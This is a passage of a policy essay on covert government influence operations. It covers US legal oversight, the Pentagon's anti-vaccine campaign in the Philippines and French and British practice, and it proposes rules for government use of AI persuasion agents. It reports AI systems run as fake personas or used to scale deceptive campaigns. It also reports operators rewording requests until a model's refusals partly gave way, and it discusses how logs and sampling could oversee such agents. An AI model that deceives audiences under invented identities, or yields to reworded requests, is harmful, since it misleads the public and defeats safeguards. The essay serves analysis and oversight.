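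U.S. law defines covert action as activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" by a government that means to hide its role. Fake Filipino accounts run from Florida fit that description. But the definition excludes "traditional" military activities, and lawyers could have argued over whether that exception covered secret social media messages far from any war. Congress settled the question in Section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, enacted on 20 December 2019. The section, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, classes every "clandestine military operation in the information environment" as a traditional military activity. It expressly covers operations for "influence" in places where there is no fighting. The defence secretary can authorise these operations without the president's signature.

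*Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2019) explains that "clandestine" used to describe an operation that its sponsor wanted nobody to notice, while "covert" described one that people might notice but its sponsor could deny. "Covert" would have been the accurate word for operations using fake accounts, which are useless unless people notice them, but Congress kept "clandestine" and defined it to include deniable operations. Chesney approved of Congress requiring a report on every such operation, however small, but thought it was "probably a mistake" to ask only for quarterly briefings when sensitive cyber operations already required notice within 48 hours.

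Congress added a 48-hour rule for psychological operations in December 2022, four months after Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described the military's fake accounts. The rule is now in the U.S. Code with the earlier provisions.

| | Covert action, normally by the CIA | Clandestine military influence operation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The president, in a written finding | The president or defence secretary authorises it; a regional commander can approve the plan |
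| When Congress learns of it | Before it starts, with exceptions | Within 48 hours after a new plan starts or its scope changes, plus quarterly briefings and a yearly report |
| Which committees | Intelligence | Armed services and appropriations |
| What they receive | The finding, and other material they request, subject to protection of sensitive sources | A notice of the aims, audience, methods, staff, cost and expected duration |
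| Exposure | The president must have a written plan for responding | The Pentagon must tell the committees promptly |

The most important difference is timing. A committee told beforehand can ask the president to drop a plan, but one told two days later can only try to shorten the operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* describes the same difference across secret operations generally, and adds that the military often mentions them only in briefings on larger campaigns. Unlike Section 1631, the covert action law also requires the president to consider whether exposure of a new undertaking could seriously damage diplomatic relations when deciding whether to report it.

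A presidential finding does not guarantee restraint either. Trump authorised the CIA's fake accounts on Chinese social media in 2019. A single finding can also cover many operations. *Covert Action and Cyber Operations*, a note in a law school casebook, cites a news report that Trump signed a sweeping finding that let the CIA run its own cyber operations without further White House approval.

### Protection for Americans, and its gaps

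The covert action law forbids any covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. Section 1631 took the military's secret online work out of the category of covert action, so this ban no longer covered it. In 2022 Congress therefore barred the Defense Department from spending money on clandestine psychological operations designed to influence the same things.

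Both bans depend on purpose. If a post aimed at Manila also reaches Filipinos in California, the post is legal as long as the operators did not design it for them. The CIA's foreign publications raised the same problem, and one official called their "fallout" at home inevitable and therefore permissible. The 2019 act requires the Pentagon to appoint a senior adviser on information operations, whose duties include running a "rigorous risk management process" to limit Americans' exposure to messages meant for foreigners and setting standards for when the department admits that a message is its own. But the act does not fix a level of exposure at which an operation has to stop.

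Another gap concerns people who speak under their own names. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon covertly fills US gov't roles with conservative military influencers* describes two kinds of appointment open to the retired officers defending Hegseth online. One has the 130-day yearly limit that Anderson mentioned, and the other, for "highly qualified experts", allows full-time work without a cap on pay. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon directed their posts, so the ban on clandestine psychological operations probably does not apply. An older law bars the department from spending money on unauthorised publicity or propaganda inside the United States. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, applied a similar rule in 2005, when it found that the Education Department broke the law by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams without making sure he disclosed the payments. But that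 rule concerns paid messages, and there is no evidence that the Pentagon paid for these posts.

These laws give foreigners much less protection. None of them forbids lying to an ally's citizens, frightening people about medicine or interfering in another country's election. They also set no criminal penalty of their own, unlike the South Korean law under which a spy chief went to prison.

Congress may not even have known which parts of the Pentagon were running influence operations online. In the same act of December 2022, it gave the department's information and cyber advisers 90 days to draw up an inventory of those parts.

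### The vaccine campaign, check by check

In peacetime, commanders used to need approval from the embassy in a country before running a psychological operation there. According to the Reuters investigation, Esper's secret order of 2019 gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the diplomats in operations against those two rivals. As a result, diplomats could object to the vaccine campaign in 2020 but not block it. The order applied even though the campaign targeted citizens of an ally, because it classified operations by the rival they opposed.

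The congressional committees should have learned of the campaign by about summer 2020, because it began that spring and Section 1631 already required quarterly briefings on all clandestine information operations. Neither the Pentagon nor the committees have said publicly whether that happened. Either the Pentagon left the campaign out, breaking a law that was a few months old, or it included the campaign and the briefing did not stop it. The notice that the law now requires might not have worked much better, because an officer could have truthfully described the aim as countering Chinese influence among Filipinos on social media. The law does not require the Pentagon to include sample posts or report a diplomat's objection.

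A presidential finding might not have stopped the campaign either, since Trump was publicly using the phrase "China virus" in March 2020. But a finding would at least have brought the plan to the White House, where someone from the State Department might have been able to oppose it.

The contractors should have been easier to control. Under the covert action law, contractors must follow either the CIA's rules or written rules adopted by the agency that employs them. Section 1631 has no equivalent clause, though Pentagon contracts carry their own rules. The Pentagon's later review found that military leaders had not kept enough control over their contractors and that the main contractor had hidden the accounts badly. Closer supervision would address the first problem and might have stopped the posts about pigs. Better concealment would address the second, but it would also have hidden the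 posts from Facebook's staff, whose complaint eventually led to the review.

In the summer of 2020, Facebook could have deleted the accounts, but it left many of them up and relied on the Pentagon's promise to stop the Covid messages. When the messages continued, Facebook had no independent body to take its evidence to, so it waited for a new administration and complained to the National Security Council.

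The council's spring 2021 order to stop took weeks or months to take full effect. Compliance would have been easy to check, because the posts were on public platforms and the military knew which accounts were its own. Nobody has explained why no one made sure the posts stopped.

The review led the Pentagon to cancel parts of Esper's order. Under the restored rules, commanders must work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence, and the policy restricts psychological operations aimed at "broad population messaging". These rules address the main faults of the vaccine campaign. But working closely with an ambassador is a weaker requirement than getting the ambassador's consent, and the restriction may have exceptions. A defence secretary could also undo the rules as quietly as Esper undid the old ones. The Pentagon's top generals still saw a use for such methods in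 2023, when, according to Reuters, they wrote in an unclassified strategy document that the military could weaken rivals with "false narratives disguised as news".

### The rules since 2025

No public document shows whether Hegseth has kept the restored rules. In December 2025, according to a Department of War memo, he ordered his policy chief to revise the Pentagon's main instruction on psychological operations by the end of September 2026 so that it uses the old name again. The public web page for that instruction, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), carries only a notice that the text is a controlled document. Readers outside the Pentagon could not tell whether the revision also changed who has to approve an operation.

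Officers are under pressure to do more of this work. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025) reports that General Bryan Fenton, then head of Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that the national security apparatus deserved an "F" for its information operations. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, says it runs "persistent" information operations in more than a dozen countries.

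The Rubio cable of 30 March 2026 told embassies to coordinate with the military's psychological operations staff but did not explain how, according to Satter (2026), *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*. FDD considers such cooperation normal because these soldiers have supported embassies for decades, for instance in Colombia. Lawfare accepts the wish for coordination but points out that the two departments have very different goals. Gedeon (2026), in *US directs embassies to team up against foreign ‘hostility’*, reports that the cable calls for American aid to carry "prominent, flag-forward branding", but thinks its plan to recruit local influencers would make American-funded messages look home-grown.

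Cooperation could strengthen the embassies' position, because diplomats who work alongside the military are more likely to learn of a bad plan early. But it could also weaken their position by giving them less reason to refuse. The diplomats who objected in 2020 were criticising someone else's operation, and had no instructions to run campaigns with the people responsible. Ambassadors now have orders to fight propaganda jointly with the military, and the cable, as reported, does not explicitly allow them to refuse.

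Congress is considering looser controls. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1*, a June 2026 package of proposed amendments to the 2027 defence bill, includes a study of letting commanders delegate approval of tactical information operations to colonels and navy captains, to enable "persistent, iterative campaigns". The 48-hour rule covers new plans approved by a regional commander and changes in the scope of existing ones, so a colonel could probably start a new set of messages under an existing plan without triggering a notice. Another amendment would require the defence secretary to decide whether information is a "warfighting domain". The practical effect is unclear, but a similar step, treating peacetime competition like war, let Esper bypass the embassies.

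Under a third amendment, Special Operations Command would brief the committee by 15 January 2027 on AI tools that map local opinion and forecast how a population will behave. The briefing would cover what commanders need, how useful the tools are and how soon they could be available, but it would not have to cover safeguards.

Hegseth's proposal to enlarge the civilian office that oversees special operations forces might help. His renaming memo also put that office in charge of the change to psychological operations. The office could grow to 100 staff if Congress agrees, according to Myers (2026) in *The civilian office overseeing special operations forces could get $45 million budget*. More civilians could supervise the contractors in Tampa more closely, if that is part of their job.

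### France and Britain

France has published more of its rules. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, presented a doctrine for online influence operations in October 2021, ten months after Facebook removed the French accounts in central Africa. The doctrine bars the armed forces from running such operations on French territory and from trying to destabilise foreign states, for example by targeting their elections. The limit on foreign elections goes further than the American laws, which protect only American politics. But neither limit mentions invented personas, so a fake account posing as a Malian would arguably comply if it praised the French army and did not try to influence an election.

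The French military used a more defensible method at Gossi, Mali, in April 2022. After it handed over a base there, a social media account accused French soldiers of leaving a mass grave. The military then released drone footage of men it identified as Russian mercenaries burying bodies nearby. It released the footage in its own name, and anyone could examine it.

French legislators have little power to check whether the military keeps to its doctrine. Parliament's joint delegation on intelligence has only eight members, and the law bars it from examining operations in progress. It oversees the intelligence services, but the military's cyber command runs the online influence work.

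Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret evidence about the main spy agencies, but it can normally examine an operation only if it is over and of significant national interest. In 2018 the committee cut short its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted. Britain's recent online deception came to light through a leak rather than through Parliament. In 2014 The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, in which a unit of GCHQ, the electronic spy agency, described posting false material online to discredit its targets. GCHQ said that all its work was lawful.

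### Outside investigators

Platforms, academics and journalists have exposed most of the known campaigns, but several of these outsiders are weaker now than they were in 2022. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed the American accounts with Graphika, lost its founding director in 2023 and did not renew DiResta's contract in 2024. It had faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation led by the Republican Jim Jordan, whose supporters accused it of helping the government to censor conservatives. Critics portrayed it as an arm of the American government, although it had helped to expose the American military. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the group. Stanford denied closing it and said its work would continue under new leadership.

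Researchers have also lost access to data. Twitter gave the two groups their data in 2022 through a programme for outside researchers, which ended after Elon Musk bought the company that October. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook. Other groups continue to investigate, and Citizen Lab traced PRISONBREAK without X's help, though not conclusively.

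Klonick (2026), in *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, argues that American platforms used to resist governments but now have strong financial and regulatory reasons to cooperate with the US government. Musk dismissed most of the staff who looked for state-run accounts, and taking X private freed it from disclosure to public shareholders. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and a defence contractor, acquired the company that owns X, according to Satter. Rubio's cable recommended X by name the following month.

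The change is real, but Klonick's account overstates how independent the companies were before it. In December 2022 the journalist Lee Fang reported in The Intercept that Twitter had protected a set of Central Command's accounts from its spam filters since 2017, at the military's request. Facebook left the military's accounts up in 2020. Musk's X did remove the fake Filipino accounts when Reuters asked about them in 2024, but Musk opposed the administration then in office. Since Trump's return, Citizen Lab has reported getting no answer about PRISONBREAK.

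European law may replace some of what researchers have lost. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. A proper archive would let investigators check DiResta's inference that the Pentagon's contractors paid for views on X. But the law covers services and risks inside the European Union, so it would do little for readers in Manila or Beirut. The Trump administration is also campaigning against the law.

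### What insiders can see

Defenders of secret campaigns reasonably argue that secrecy need not defeat oversight, because legislators and inspectors with security clearances can read what journalists cannot. The Pentagon's review, for example, found other improper messaging that no reporter has described. The Congressional Research Service (2019) calls congressional oversight one of the few ways the public can be confident that intelligence work is effective, legal and in line with American values.

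But that review began after Facebook complained, and it grew after the Stanford report. The Katzenbach committee met because *Ramparts* had the story of the students, and the Senate investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 after The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. In each case the government already had the files but looked into them properly only when outsiders forced it to. Inside checks may also work quietly, since the public would probably not know if a committee had talked a president out of a covert campaign. Still, the known cases give little reason to expect committees to make up for weaker outside investigators, especially when the committees must cover operations in dozens of countries.

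Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside American departments, could in principle do more. The Pentagon's inspector can demand the contractor's records and the unpublished instruction, and can interview the diplomats who objected. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were illegal, but did not order the government to reinstate the inspectors. Future inspectors therefore know that a president can dismiss them illegally without having to give them their jobs back.

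## Rules proposed for governments' use of AI persuasion tools

In 2020 American overseers failed to control a few hundred accounts run by contractors. US Special Operations Command now wants software that could run many more accounts and reply to people on its own.

### What governments have asked for

In August 2025 The Intercept described a list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included AI agents, or groups of language models with specialised roles, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command wanted to influence foreign audiences, "suppress dissenting arguments" and "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". Its reason was that the internet moves too fast for soldiers to keep up.

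"Suppress" could mean answering critics or burying them under automated replies. Neither speed nor scale requires secrecy, since an AI agent that named US Central Command at the start of every reply could post as quickly and as often as one posing as a student in Manila.

No purchase of such a system is publicly known, but related work continues. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), a paper from the special operations forces' university, urges them to build "deepfake counter-messaging" into their doctrine. The phrase could mean exposing an enemy's deepfakes or answering with one's own. In December 2025, SOCOM invited companies to demonstrate AI agents in Florida in April 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *SOCOM Invites Third Parties to Showcase Agentic AI Capabilities* (2025), though that request concerned special operations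 in general. The contractor Aptima announced an early-stage award from SOCOM to develop a system that tracks how narratives spread and how audiences respond to them.

Outside the United States, the clearest signs come from sellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces an election-manipulation platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build it. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysians and profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Its operators sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, apparently without success. Someone also requested a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account.

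The platform was disguised as a tool against disinformation. A government seeking protection could therefore end up buying a tool for attack, which is close to Heidy Khlaaf's objection that defensive and offensive tools are the same technology.

### Limits on content and audience

Together, scholars, the French military, American lawmakers and the AI companies have proposed enough limits to make a fairly complete code. No government is known to have adopted all of them.

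Jessica Brandt wants democracies to ban invented people and fake grassroots movements, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* imposes such a ban on customers. They may not create fake people, outlets or organisations to mislead readers about who is speaking or "how widely a view is held". Invented people can mislead readers about how widely a view is held even when everything they post is true. If fifty invented Iranians quote Amnesty International accurately, readers still get a false idea of how many Iranians share that view. The main objection to a ban is that undercover officers need false identities to get inside a terrorist group's private channels. But they use those identities to learn about suspects, so a rule against persuading the public with invented people would still allow their work.

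Nearly everyone would also ban statements that the sponsor knows to be false, with an exception for deceiving enemy forces in war, such as the CIA's story about the stranded airman. This ban is too weak for AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot told to argue from information can make many false claims, and an official who never read its replies would not know about them and so would not break the rule. The sponsor should instead be responsible for any false claim it did not take reasonable steps to check. Checking by hand would be far too slow for live conversations, but a second AI model could do most of it, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

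Charles Kenny's proposal to keep intelligence operations out of public health would have covered the posts about Chinese vaccines if it extended to the military. There is a good case for adding disasters, since people in danger act on a message at once, without waiting for a correction. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake audio clip that a Russian group released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In the clip, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

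This rule is hardest to defend when the message is true. Suppose a rival is spreading a deadly rumour about a vaccine in a country that distrusts Washington, and an anonymous correction could save lives. Local doctors or the World Health Organization could make the same correction under their own names, and the United States could support them openly. If it acted secretly and was found out, people spreading the rumour could point to a real covert operation, as they did in Pakistan.

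France's 2021 doctrine bars its forces from targeting foreign elections, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from interfering in elections at home or abroad. Someone who accepts Cécile Fabre's argument for interfering in some elections could still support a general ban if the legislature, not the agency, approved each exception. Such a ban is hard to draft because almost any political subject matters in some election. A workable version might forbid covert messages from mentioning candidates, parties or voting, and stop all covert messaging in the country for a fixed period before an election.

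The rule against targeting one's own citizens is already law in the United States, but it is hard to enforce because posts cross borders. AI agents make enforcement harder because they answer whoever writes to them. An agent could end conversations with people who seemed to be citizens of the country running it, but to guess who they were it would have to profile everyone it talked to. A fixed limit on the share of domestic readers, measured from the platform's audience figures, would be less intrusive.

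Byman and colleagues start from a presumption against government deepfakes, and OpenAI forbids customers from using people's likenesses without consent where viewers might mistake the result for real. A fake of a real person can endanger that person, as the PRISONBREAK music video did. The strongest objection is that a fabricated video might bring down a dictator who is planning genocide. But if the fake later came to light, other dictators could dismiss genuine footage as another Western forgery, a benefit that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". A wartime exception could allow governments to deceive only enemy forces, for a limited time, and without imitating anyone the law of war protects.

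### Supervising software that talks back

Rules on content are hard to apply to a system that holds conversations, because nobody can read its replies before they go out. A spokesman for Special Operations Command told The Intercept that Pentagon policy requires "human oversight and decision-making" for all its AI tools, but he did not say what a person would have to decide, or how often.

OpenAI's principles for national security work, published in July 2026, suggest an answer, although they were written with weapons in mind. When an AI system is involved in the use of force, people must make informed decisions about the conditions for its use, including the type of target, how long the system may operate and over what area, but they need not approve every action the system takes. For persuasion, an officer could approve the system's instructions, topics, audience, dates and the largest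 number of people it may contact. The system would have to stop on reaching any of those limits. A committee could read these terms in an afternoon, and replies within the approved limits would need no further permission, which meets the officers' complaint about speed.

One-to-one conversation needs a stricter rule because it moved opinion most in the experiments. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots, and agents that talk directly to outside users, to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product itself. The experiment with labelled messages suggests that such a disclosure reduces persuasion only slightly.

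If a chatbot discloses that it is a machine but not who runs it, people may assume it is neutral and find it more persuasive than they would if they suspected bias. Disclosure rules should therefore require both facts, though governments will resist naming the sponsor.

OpenAI wants officials with the necessary authority and expertise to oversee high-risk government uses of AI, supported where necessary by audit logs, software that detects misuse or AI oversight tools. Complete logs would be an improvement on 2020, when nobody checked whether a promise to stop the Covid posts was kept. If one message in every thousand breaks a rule, a random sample of 3,000 messages has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one such message. One reviewer reading 300 messages a day would finish the sample in ten working days. A fault one tenth as common would need a sample ten times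 as large, so random checks are better suited to common faults than to a rare message aimed at one person. Software can flag such rare messages, provided the overseers choose it rather than the agency running the campaign.

Logs also create a danger that the proposals barely cover. A record of what thousands of Iranians told a friendly stranger about their government would be very useful to Iran's security services if it leaked. The agency could keep the text for overseers but store names and account details separately and delete them quickly. Some people would still be recognisable from what they had written, which is a good reason to have fewer such conversations.

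A named official should sign each approval. Byman and colleagues propose that the president approve each deepfake at first, and the covert action law already requires the president's signature. A commander who signs off on an AI system's instructions cannot later blame the contractor for what the instructions allowed.

Delayed disclosure already exists, but it is slow. Richard Helms's objections to the 1967 rule are public because the State Department prints such papers in its historical series, which a 1991 law requires it to publish within 30 years of the events. With a five-year limit, many officials would still be in their jobs when their campaigns were disclosed. A fixed date would also make exposure certain, so planners could no longer count on a campaign staying secret. Agencies would object that disclosure endangers local helpers, but they could withhold names and places and still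 publish the aims, messages and cost.

### What the law covers now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulative AI. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It might cover a post that frightened someone out of a vaccination, but almost certainly not a fake student persona that changed a reader's opinion of Iran's foreign policy.

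The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. It would not cover a French army unit that ran AI personas in Mali, or a contractor doing the same work for the army. The exclusion is less clear for civilian ministries. If an agency like Israel's Diaspora Ministry hired a firm to lobby European politicians through AI personas, its lawyers would have to argue that the work was exclusively for national security. Such a case is possible because the Act can apply to foreign operators whose systems produce output used in the EU, but it would not help readers in the Philippines or Iran.

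American policy on military AI concentrates on force and on the rights of Americans. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, governs weapons. A framework issued with President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade several uses, such as removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons, but did not forbid using AI to persuade foreigners. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. American law lets the defence secretary authorise secret influence operations, so those terms would cover using AI in them. That leaves the general law on approval and notice to Congress, which does not distinguish between messages written by a contractor and those written by an AI agent.

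### The companies' terms

AI companies' rules are stricter on deception than any of these laws, at least for ordinary customers. Anthropic prohibits them from hiding who sponsors messages meant to influence public opinion, spreading false health information, or planting misleading material for search engines and chatbots to repeat. Google's generative AI policy prohibits impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the aim is to deceive. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models prohibit disinformation and fake online engagement.

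All four companies allow exceptions. Anthropic may write contracts with certain governments that adapt its restrictions to their "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. When it announced its first exceptions for American agencies in 2024, it said that its ban on disinformation campaigns still applied to those agencies. The current policy does not include that assurance. Google allows exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies in November 2024, although its standard terms bar military use.

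OpenAI's position is the most fully documented. National security customers need its approval, and it may exempt particular partners from its other rules case by case. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's principles cover its existing work for the Pentagon. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, and evasion of the law or oversight. They do not mention covert influence, and they expressly allow for intelligence and offensive military operations.

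OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets red lines on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, but none on persuasion. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the contract allows "all lawful purposes". A secret campaign that the Pentagon hid from Congress would break OpenAI's principles, but one properly reported to the armed services committees would not. OpenAI's rule against deceit would still prohibit the reported campaign unless the company granted an exemption, and the public would probably never learn whether it had.

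Model refusals also enforce some of these rules. Anthropic described a case in which pro-Russian operators in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operators attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operators of the Malaysian platform reworded requests until they got part of what they wanted. So refusals can remove the most dangerous item from a campaign without stopping the rest.

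### Do the companies report on democracies too?

OpenAI's definition of a covert influence operation applies to anyone. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines it as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind it or what they intend. In 2024 OpenAI applied the definition to Stoic, an Israeli firm, in the same round of announcements as Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. OpenAI named the firm and its country but no government.

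OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers only Russian and Iranian operations. The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America seem not to have known whom they were working for. The Iranian operation used at least seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale, on which Stoic had scored 2.

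OpenAI and Anthropic treat sponsors fairly evenly. OpenAI did not tie the Russian group to a particular state agency and thought the Iranian one looked like a commercial firm for hire. It had been about as cautious with Stoic. Anthropic also names companies in democracies, including LKM Company, a French advertising agency that it linked to roughly 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed their politics to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic found no evidence that a government was directing them, and no one has shown a connection between the agency and the French military accounts of 2020.

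OpenAI's language is less even-handed. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes part of the company's mission as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from interfering covertly in democratic societies. An American campaign aimed at Latin Americans meets OpenAI's definition of covert influence but falls outside that statement. The American and Russian campaigns also closely resemble each other. The Russian think tank's staff were in much the same position as the students and writers who did not know the CIA was paying them, and the Pentagon-linked sites also carried bylines that nobody could verify.

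Neither company is known to have reported a campaign run by the American government. The government may not use their services for this work, may hide it well, or may have permission, in which case the campaign would break no rule and would not belong in a report on misuse. It is unclear from the two companies' reports which explanation is right, so the lack of American cases is weak evidence of either restraint by the government or bias by the companies. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many governments they exempt from their rules on deception, without describing any operation.

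### Models without a landlord

An AI company's terms of use constrain only operators who depend on its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so a ban by one developer may interrupt only part of it. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" stresses Chinese models that operators can download and run on their own machines. IntelEye also ran models on its own machines, and a democracy's military could do the same with a downloadable American model.

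Governments can also fight terms they dislike. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

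Although the dispute was not about propaganda, a company that refused to let the military use its model to run fake personas would be limiting lawful use in the same way and could face the same penalty. Other AI companies have probably noticed this risk. Rules meant to last therefore have to bind the government that runs the campaign, whichever model it uses.

### The rules applied to four campaigns

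The table tests the proposed rules on campaigns whose content is fairly well known. "No known breach" means only that nobody has published evidence of one.

| Rule | Posts against Chinese vaccines, 2020–21 | PRISONBREAK, 2025 | Seven Pentagon-linked sites, 2023–26 | French accounts in Africa, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented people | Broken | Broken | Unclear: many unverified bylines | Broken |
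| No false content | Broken | Broken | Mostly kept in the articles checked | Unclear |
| No health or disaster messages | Broken | Broken: called a bombed area safe | No known breach | No known breach |
| No foreign elections | No known breach | No election, but calls for an uprising | No known breach | Unclear: posted about Russian meddling before a vote |
| No targeting of own citizens | No known breach | No known breach | No known breach | No known breach |
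| No deepfakes of real people | No known breach | Broken | No known breach | No known breach |
| No unsupervised agents or hidden AI chats | No known breach | No known breach | No known breach | No known breach |
| Named approval and later disclosure | Secret until Reuters exposed it | Nobody has admitted it | Approving officer unknown | Ministry did not assign responsibility |

Several rules would have stopped the vaccine posts. The ban on health messages would have been the easiest to apply, because an officer could have seen from the plan alone that the posts were forbidden, without having to decide whether a claim about pork gelatin was true.

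PRISONBREAK breaks more of the rules than any other campaign, but the ban on interfering in elections does not cover its main purpose, which was to start an uprising. The French doctrine is better on this point because it also forbids destabilising foreign states. A wartime exception for deepfakes would not have excused the video of the singers, which appeared about two months after the ceasefire and was aimed at civilians.

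Only the ban on invented people clearly covers the French accounts. If a government would accept only one of these rules, this ban would be the best choice, because it would have stopped three of the four campaigns.

The seven Pentagon-linked sites comply with most of the rules but still mislead readers. They reported mostly on real events but slanted the coverage, and most readers never saw the funding notice. Anthropic's ban on concealing sponsorship might apply, though the Pentagon could argue that the sponsor's name was one click away.

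A further rule would close that gap by requiring the sponsor's name on every post and advertisement, in the reader's language and visible without a click. The experiment with RT's election stories suggests that a label does much good only when it is too prominent to miss. The military would object that fewer people would believe the posts. That may be true, but the readers lost would be those who believed the posts only because they did not know who was speaking. The articles would still be slanted, but readers could weigh them as they would any government's case against its rival.

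## Would rivals answer restraint with restraint?

A democracy that adopted these rules would give up methods that Russia, China and Iran could go on using. Supporters of restraint argue that democracies cannot build an international norm against covert influence while breaking it themselves, because other governments will see their complaints as hypocrisy. Sceptics answer that authoritarian governments will behave the same way whatever democracies do. Both could be right, because countries such as Brazil or Indonesia can adopt a norm even if Moscow ignores it.

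Supporters of restraint have a good recent example from May 2021, when experts from 25 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a United Nations report that described a "worrying increase" in states' malicious use of covert online information campaigns. The Pentagon's fake accounts were still posting deceptive messages about Covid at the time. A Philippine diplomat who knew about the accounts could have quoted the report against the United States.

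### Is deception coercion?

No treaty deals specifically with covert online persuasion, so lawyers usually start from the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice set out the test in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for arming rebels in Nicaragua. To be unlawful, an intervention must be coercive and concern something a state may decide for itself, such as its political system. The court called coercion "the very essence" of intervention, as the African Union recalls in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a collection of national positions kept by a NATO-affiliated research centre.

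Persuasion normally leaves people free to refuse. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that coercion must involve some pressure, or nobody could tell it from an attempt to influence. The African Union similarly defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain a foreign state's will. Smulders, in *Subversive Disinformation*, concludes that an operation may violate a state's sovereignty but breaks the rule on intervention only if its sponsor intends to coerce. By contrast, the Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* argues that the coercion test is outdated because online disinformation can do serious harm without meeting it.

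The non-intervention rule protects a state's control over its own decisions, not each citizen's, so it isn't enough to argue that deception is a kind of force because deceived people have not really chosen. A better test is whether a campaign stops a government from carrying out its policy, and some governments have moved towards that view. The New Zealand government says the rule could be broken by manipulating a vote count, or by a prolonged disinformation operation that significantly undermines a state's public health efforts during a pandemic. Poland holds, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, that a wide-scale, targeted disinformation campaign may break the rule, particularly if it causes unrest that the state has to respond to.

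New Zealand's example comes close to describing the posts against Chinese vaccines, though a lawyer would struggle to prove the "significantly" part because nobody can measure the posts' effect. PRISONBREAK tried to cause the sort of unrest that Poland has in mind, but apparently failed. The slanted articles on the seven Pentagon-linked sites would be lawful on almost any reading.

Human rights law protects individuals, but its reach abroad is disputed. In the Oxford Process's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, 111 international lawyers agreed that states must not run information operations that violate the rights to life, health or freedom of opinion of people "within their jurisdiction". That wording covers South Korean voters and Kashmiri journalists, who live under Indian authority, but probably not a Filipino reading an American post in Manila. Some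 UN experts would extend the protection to people abroad whose lives a state's actions foreseeably affect, but the United States denies that its main human rights treaty binds it outside its territory. The lawyers also want every state to protect people in its jurisdiction from other states' campaigns. Under that rule, the Philippine government would have had to deal with the vaccine posts without knowing who was behind them.

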